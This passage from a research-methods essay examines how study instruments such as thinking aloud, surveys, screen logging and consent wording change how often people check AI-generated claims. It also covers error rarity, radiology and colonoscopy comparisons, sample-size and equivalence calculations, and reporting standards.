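The most important difference may be how often the AI is wrong. Yazan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and the critical-thinking study all made half of the AI's statements wrong. Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals an error, while each missed error wastes 20 minutes later. If half of the claims are false, a check saves ten minutes on average. If one in a hundred is false, it saves only 12 seconds, less than the minute it takes. Even with no one watching, a sensible person would check every claim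 in the first case and none in the second.

People may also check less in a study than at work because the stakes are lower. Yazan and colleagues paid participants £0.10 for each question they answered, and a wrong answer had no consequences outside the study, whereas a mistake in a client's report can be embarrassing or expensive. The low stakes could therefore hide some of the extra checking caused by the recording.

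In daily life, people also have to fit checking around other work, whereas a study gives them time with nothing else to do. Yazan and colleagues kept participants on each question for at least ten seconds and asked them which option the chatbot had chosen. These steps made sure everyone saw the answer, but a hurried user of a real chatbot may not read that carefully.

How often people check can also change as they get used to a tool. On Asta, clicks on the evidence behind a claim became 27% more frequent between a user's first and fourth query. A study of first-time users might miss this increase, although people who return for a fourth query may be unusually keen. People could also learn to stop checking a tool that rarely makes mistakes.

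Finally, the participants differ. Anthropic suspects that its sample leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI, while online experiments often recruit people who take many surveys and have learned to expect tricks. Since some people always check and others never do, recruitment alone could produce a large gap in checking rates.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

When errors are rare, people have less incentive to check and also catch a smaller share of the errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed the second effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers searched cluttered screens for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the screens contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

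Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that this is mainly a shift in the decision criterion, c. People who rarely find anything become more willing to say nothing is there, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

Experts show a similar pattern. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the session.

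If people checking AI output behaved the same way as radiologists, they could catch 88% of the false claims in a study where half the claims were false, but only 70% in daily use. For 1,000 claims with ten false ones, a manager relying on the study would expect about one missed error, but there would be three. The figures for AI output may well differ, because a reader can settle many factual claims by opening a source, whereas a radiologist has to judge a faint pattern.

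The mammogram study also can't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of other differences between the session and a normal working day, including the radiologists' knowledge that they were in a study. The experiment with the tools isolated rarity, so rarity probably explains at least part of the difference. Researchers should therefore be wary of using catch rates from tasks full of errors to estimate how many AI errors people miss at work, even when the recording is unobtrusive.

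### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, found a difference in the opposite direction. Nine experienced radiologists read a set of mammograms that included ones they had previously interpreted in the clinic, and the researchers compared their two decisions about whether to call each woman back for further tests. In the clinic, the radiologists performed significantly better on average (p = .035) and differed less from one another.

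This fits poorly with the assumption that taking part in a study makes people try harder. The laboratory readings could not affect any patient's care, so the radiologists may have been less careful with them. They were also working outside their usual routine. However, the comparison may have favored the clinic, because doctors are more likely to find and confirm a cancer when a woman is called back.

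The two mammogram studies may conflict less than they seem to. Evans and colleagues' figures of 30% and 12% count only missed cancers, while Gur and colleagues also considered healthy women called back unnecessarily. A radiologist who calls back more women in a study can find more cancers and still perform worse overall. The same can be true of an analyst who rejects more of an AI's claims when observed.

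Neither study involved AI, and reading an image is different from checking somebody else's conclusion. Colonoscopy is a closer comparison because AI systems can now mark possible polyps on the live video, and the doctor has to decide whether each mark deserves attention. The usual measure is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In randomised trials, AI clearly helps doctors find adenomas during colonoscopy. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan et al., 2023) combined 21 trials with more than 18,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44% of patients when they used AI and 36% when they didn't. *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* (Patel et al., 2024) combined studies that had not assigned patients at random, many of them closer to routine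 practice. In those studies, the rates were 44% with AI and 38% without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that doctors in a trial give more attention to the AI's marks. They know which procedures use the AI, and doctors who hope it works may look harder when it is switched on. This condition-dependent reactivity would make the AI look more useful than it is in an ordinary clinic.

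The evidence for this is weak, though. In the studies without random assignment, the relative increase in detection was 11% (95% confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 28% increase). The 24% increase in the trials lies inside that interval, so the benefit could be the same in both settings. The two sets of studies also involved different doctors and patients, whereas Gur and colleagues compared each radiologist's decisions in the laboratory with the same person's decisions in the clinic.

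## How can a study measure and reduce its own effect on checking?

The most direct way to measure an instrument's effect on checking is to have some randomly chosen participants do the same task without it. Testing whether the instrument also distorts a comparison, such as one between two AI tools, takes four groups and often more than a thousand people. Smaller studies can't measure their own effect precisely. They can reduce it, but they usually lose some information about what people were thinking.

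### How thinking aloud can hide a useful feature

Suppose a researcher tests whether links to sources help people catch an error in an AI report. Half of the participants get a plain report, half get one with links, and everyone thinks aloud. The catch rates are 60% without links and 65% with them, so the researcher concludes that links hardly help. The table also shows the rates the researcher would have found if participants had worked in silence.

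| Condition | Plain report | Report with links | Effect of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Thinking aloud | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

This is an example of condition-dependent reactivity. Thinking aloud leads people to look for evidence even without links, so the researcher underestimates the benefit of links by 15 points.

*Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in health research. In a trial of whether keeping a weight diary helps people, researchers might also have everyone weigh themselves regularly to measure the result. The control group then gets part of the benefit of a diary, so the diary looks less useful than it is.

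The remedy is a crossed experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to all four cells of the table. The distortion is the difference between the two effects of links, which statisticians call an interaction:

(65 − 60) − (60 − 40) = −15 percentage points

An interaction of zero would mean that thinking aloud did not distort the difference between the two catch rates, even if it raised both. Researchers should do the same calculation for false alarms.

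Researchers should also say whether they measured the interaction in odds or in percentage points. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) discusses how an interaction can be positive in odds and negative in percentage points. For example, links might raise the catch rate from 50% to 70% when people work silently and from 80% to 95% when they think aloud. The second gain is five points smaller, but it multiplies the odds of catching the error by 4.8, compared with 2.3 for the first.

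### How many people the comparison needs

If each person either catches the error or misses it, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × S / D²

D is the difference the researchers want to detect, and S is the sum of p(1 − p) over the groups, where p is each group's catch rate. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the interaction, S is 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.9475 and D is 0.15, so n is about 330.

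| What the researchers want to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Links raise the catch rate from 40% to 60% in silence | 95 | 190 |
| Thinking aloud changes the effect of links by 15 points | 330 | 1,320 |
| Links raise the catch rate from 60% to 65% aloud | 1,470 | 2,940 |

Detecting the interaction takes so many people because its estimate combines the chance errors of four groups. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, such as the effect of links averaged over silence and speech. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

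The number of participants needed also depends on how the instrument changes the effect, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out. If thinking aloud reversed the effect of links, from +20 points to −20, about 50 people per group would be enough. But an instrument is more likely to weaken an effect than to reverse it. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, when an effect shrinks by 70%, each group must be four times as large as in the study of the original effect. In the example, the effect shrinks by 75%, and the groups must be about three and a half times as large.

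Studies of how people use technology are usually much smaller. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) examined quantitative papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found a median sample of 40. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine) found that the most common sample size across all papers at the 2014 conference was 12. The 29 usability studies that Hertzum reviewed had a median of 30 users.

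With 40 people split into four groups, the crossed experiment would have about an 8% chance of detecting the 15-point distortion. An observed distortion would have to be about 60 points to be statistically significant, so a study this small would either miss the distortion or greatly exaggerate it. Few researchers seem to calculate in advance how many people a study needs. Ortloff and colleagues cite a finding that only five of 519 experimental papers at CHI used this calculation, called a power analysis.

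To find out whether thinking aloud changes the effect of links, researchers need to test the difference between the effect in silence and the effect aloud. A common shortcut is to test each effect separately and conclude that thinking aloud matters if only one is significant, which Data Colada calls bad reasoning. With 95 people per group and exactly the catch rates in the example, the effect of links would be clearly significant in silence and far from significant aloud, but the difference between the two effects would have a p-value of about .13. The data would therefore not show that thinking aloud had changed the effect of links.

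A study needs fewer people if each person judges more claims. If each person judged ten false claims and each person's answers correlated at 0.2, about 93 people per group would be enough to detect the 15-point distortion. But if one claim in ten is false, a report needs 100 claims to include ten false ones. Making most of the claims false would shorten the task, but people might check differently when errors are so common.

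### When can researchers call an instrument harmless?

Suppose that 9 of 15 people catch an error in silence and 10 of 15 catch it while thinking aloud. The difference is far from significant, but it would be wrong to report that thinking aloud had no effect. The 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 22 percentage points to a gain of 36, so thinking aloud could easily have even the 20-point effect in the example. Lakens (2017) notes that researchers often mistake a nonsignificant difference for evidence of no effect.

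Equivalence testing can support a claim that an effect is too small to matter. Researchers first decide how large an effect would matter, for example five points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a larger loss and the other to rule out a larger gain. If each test uses a 5% threshold, both pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

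The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes doesn't change people's mood. They treat any difference under half a point on the rating scale as unimportant. With 15 people per group and a difference of 0.32 points, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same difference, it runs from −0.498 to −0.142, so the researchers can conclude that mood differed, but by too little to matter.

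A study needs about 410 people per group to show that thinking aloud shifts a catch rate of about 60% by less than ten percentage points, assuming it truly has no effect. Lowering the limit to five points raises the number to about 1,640 per group. To show that thinking aloud changes the effect of links by less than ten points, a study needs about 820 people in each of four groups.

The limit on acceptable distortion should depend on what the researchers want to conclude. A ten-point distortion could reverse the conclusion about a tool that adds five points, but not about one that adds 40. Researchers need to set the limit before they see the data, or they can choose one that the result already meets.

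### Deciding whether a study needs such a test

French and colleagues make 14 recommendations that help researchers decide when this effort is worthwhile. The recommendations cover judging whether measurement is likely to bias a trial, deciding whether to collect data on this bias, and designing the trial to avoid it. They come from MERIT (Measurement Reactions in Trials), a project that included an evidence review, a survey of experts and a 2018 workshop.

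French and colleagues don't think every trial needs a special test for bias caused by measurement. Asking people about a behavior tends to change it only slightly, and they consider the resulting bias often small enough to ignore. They recommend first looking for warning signs, such as participants who are well educated, know which outcome the researchers care about or are doing something with a clear social norm. Bias is also more likely if the study is short, takes place in a laboratory or measures people repeatedly.

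A laboratory study in which students look for errors in AI reports could easily have all of these. But the list is based on expert judgment about health trials, and nobody seems to have tested whether it predicts reactivity in studies of AI use. It is more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating the size of an effect.

Several of the recommendations apply to checking, including the advice to avoid measures that resemble the treatment. People walk more when they wear a pedometer they can read, so it is not a neutral measure in a trial meant to increase walking. In a study of checking, a counter that shows "3 of 10 sources opened" would have the same problem.

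Another recommendation is to use the same measures in every group. If only the people with a new AI tool answer questions about it after each claim, those questions may cause some of the extra checking that researchers attribute to the tool. Using the same measures prevents this, but not the kind of distortion in the example with links. French and colleagues say that measuring as little as possible is usually the least problematic approach.

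They also suggest giving only some participants the measures meant to explain why a treatment works. A study of checking could have 400 people work in silence with only a background log, and 40 others think aloud. Researchers would use the silent group to measure how often people check and the think-aloud group to find possible reasons. If they assign people to the groups at random, they can also estimate the effect of thinking aloud. The estimate would be imprecise, but a meta-analysis could later combine it with estimates from other studies.

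### Reducing the effect of speaking

A group that works silently removes the effect of speaking, but its members still know they are in a study. If their screens are also recorded and an observer sits next to them, comparing them with the think-aloud group shows only what speaking adds. To measure the combined effect of all their instruments, researchers have to compare the full procedure with the least intrusive one they can run, such as a log that participants can ignore.

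In the group that thinks aloud, a moderator can limit the effect by saying only "keep talking". *Talking About Thinking Aloud* reports that usability professionals nevertheless prefer to ask questions during the task. With only neutral prompts, the researcher may never learn why an analyst trusted a source. Neutral prompts also don't completely prevent explanations. In four studies that Hertzum classifies as using the classic procedure, between 14% and 34% of what people said while working was an explanation or a description of a problem.

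Practice should reduce the need to prompt people to speak. Russo and colleagues spent a whole session training participants on a number puzzle, then gave them ten practice problems before each task. They had to prompt people only about once every 50 problems. That much training would be hard to fit into most studies, but even a short warm-up helps people get used to speaking. The warm-up shouldn't involve finding mistakes, since that would teach people to expect them, and the silent group should do the same warm-up silently.

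Researchers can also leave the room, or run the study online and have software prompt participants. Participants then can't watch the researcher's reactions, but they still have an audience because they know someone may listen to the recording. The researcher also can't help anyone who misunderstands the task or stops talking.

### Moving questions or testing their effect

Questions before a task can make people more suspicious. Suppose a survey asks how often AI systems make mistakes, and participants then try a tool that highlights doubtful claims. If the survey has already put everyone on guard, the highlighting may appear to have little effect. A Solomon four-group design tests for this by giving one group the survey and the tool, another only the survey, another only the tool, and the last neither. This is the same design as the crossed experiment, with the survey as the instrument,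 and it needs as many people. French and colleagues recommend it only when several warning signs suggest a serious problem.

A simpler solution is to leave out the survey and rely on random assignment to make the groups similar, which works well if the groups are large. Researchers can also move the survey to the end, but having just found three errors will probably change people's answers about how often AI makes mistakes.

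Confidence ratings are harder to postpone until the end of the task. After checking ten claims, an analyst may not remember how sure they felt about the second, and may have changed their mind since. Researchers could show a few randomly chosen claims again at the end and ask for ratings only on those. They would get less data, and the ratings would describe confidence at that point, but the questions could no longer affect the checks.

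### Disturbing the task or relying on memory

A retrospective report, in which people describe their thoughts after finishing, also does not interfere with the task, but they may misremember. Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or invention in such reports, and the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study remembered warning signals that had not been there.

Playing back a screen recording gives people a memory cue. Hertzum considers omitting this cue risky, especially if the researcher asks questions instead. The evidence on accuracy is fairly encouraging for simple facts. In a study by Guan and colleagues, 88% of the screen elements that people mentioned afterwards matched an eye-tracking record of what they had looked at. The rest were errors, including 3% that referred to things they had not looked at. But this comparison can't show whether people gave their real reasons, or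 how many thoughts they left out.

A recording helps least with claims that people accept without checking, because the playback shows only a page scrolling past. People can easily invent reasons for having trusted these claims. Adding their eye movements to the playback would at least show which claims they read.

People may also work differently if they know they will have to explain themselves later. One user in Hertzum's review said the need to remember the search had been "in the back of my mind". Watching the recording can also be stressful. In one study, researchers stopped the playback for three of five frail older people because seeing their own mistakes upset them. An analyst who sees themselves approve a false claim might become defensive and give a better reason than the one they had at the time.

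Retrospective reports also usually take longer. In one test of a healthcare system, sessions averaged 87 minutes with a report afterwards and 50 minutes with thinking aloud. But people probably offer more explanations in retrospective reports, which researchers studying AI use often want. Researchers can ask for reasons after the last task, so that the questions don't affect any of the recorded checks.

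Direct comparisons of thinking aloud and reporting afterwards are often too small to help researchers choose between them. In *Talk It Out* (Schreurs, Vullers and colleagues, 2025), ten biomedical students took a verbal selection test, five thinking aloud and five reporting afterwards. Those who thought aloud said more, explained their reasoning more clearly and scored higher. But with five people per group, the scores could be higher because abler students happened to be in the think-aloud group. Schreurs and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

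### Consent when full disclosure would change behavior

If a consent form says "we will count how many sources you open", participants may open more sources than they otherwise would. Researchers can instead disclose the recording in general terms, for example "software will record activity in your browser window so that we can study how people work with AI reports". Participants then know what data the researchers are collecting but not which behavior the researchers will count. After the session, the researchers explain the full purpose of the study.

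French and colleagues describe some pedometer studies in which people wore sealed devices that researchers called "posture monitors", and did not walk more than usual. This is active deception, because people are told something false about what the device measures. A study of checking rarely needs this, since a general description is true and probably has much of the same benefit.

Researchers need to justify even leaving information out. French and colleagues say that researchers should explain the omission in the study protocol and the application for ethical approval, show that the research has strong scientific merit and plan for possible harm. They should also withhold as little as possible for as short a time as possible. In a study of AI errors, the researchers should correct every planted false claim during the debriefing, so that no participant leaves believing one. It is also sensible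 to let participants withdraw their data once they know what the study was about.

Workplace studies need more care because a screen recording can capture client files or messages from colleagues who never agreed to take part. Employees may also find it hard to refuse if their manager supports the study, and a record of skipped checks could damage someone's career. Researchers can limit the log to one window, keep individual results from the employer and say so in the consent form. These steps protect participants and should also give them less reason to check more than usual. However, the log will miss checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call to a colleague.

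### Thinking aloud with hundreds of people

Think-aloud studies have stayed small partly because transcribing and coding speech takes so long. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both tasks. They had 640 people think aloud online while solving puzzles that involved combining four numbers to make 24. One AI model transcribed the speech, and another turned each transcript into a map of the steps the person had tried.

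Human coders took an average of 8 hours 15 minutes to code 50 attempts, so all 4,947 would take 816 hours. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in less than two hours for $74. Its maps agreed less with the human coders' maps than those maps agreed with each other, but newer models may do better. Researchers who use this method to compare AI tools should still code a sample from every group by hand. Otherwise, a coding mistake that is more common with one tool could look like a difference in checking.

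Automation makes the think-aloud half of a crossed experiment much cheaper, but researchers still have to recruit and pay every participant. Wurgaft and colleagues paid a base rate of $6.35 for a session of about half an hour. At that rate, the 1,320 people in the example would cost about $8,400 before bonuses and fees, which is a lot for a student project but affordable for many research groups.

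The experiment's silent group had only 60 people. They solved 53% of the puzzles, compared with 49% for people thinking aloud on the same puzzles (p = .067), and took an average of 118 seconds, compared with 125. Wurgaft and colleagues found no evidence that thinking aloud changed which puzzles were hard, but it is still unclear whether it made people less accurate. Recruiting more silent participants would have been an easy way to find out, because their sessions need no transcription or coding.

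The experiment also shows that people recorded alone may say too little to analyse. Software reminded participants to speak if they had said too little in the previous 20 seconds, but the researchers still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the transcript contained nothing relevant. Excluding quiet people from only one group can make thinking aloud look helpful, as can losing people who drop out. A fair test of reactivity should keep everyone's answers and exclude attempts without relevant speech only when analysing speech.

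### What a paper should report

Readers can't judge how an instrument may have affected checking unless the paper describes it in detail. A paper on checking should include:

- the exact instructions, the wording of every prompt and how often researchers used it;
- when participants answered each question, and whether they could see the AI's output at the time;
- what participants knew about the study's purpose, the recording and who would see it;
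- which groups used each instrument, and how many people worked without it;
- catch rates, false alarm rates and times for each group, with confidence intervals;
- the number of people and answers excluded from each group, with reasons;
- for any claim that an instrument had no effect, the largest effect the researchers would have considered unimportant, and whether they chose it before seeing the data.
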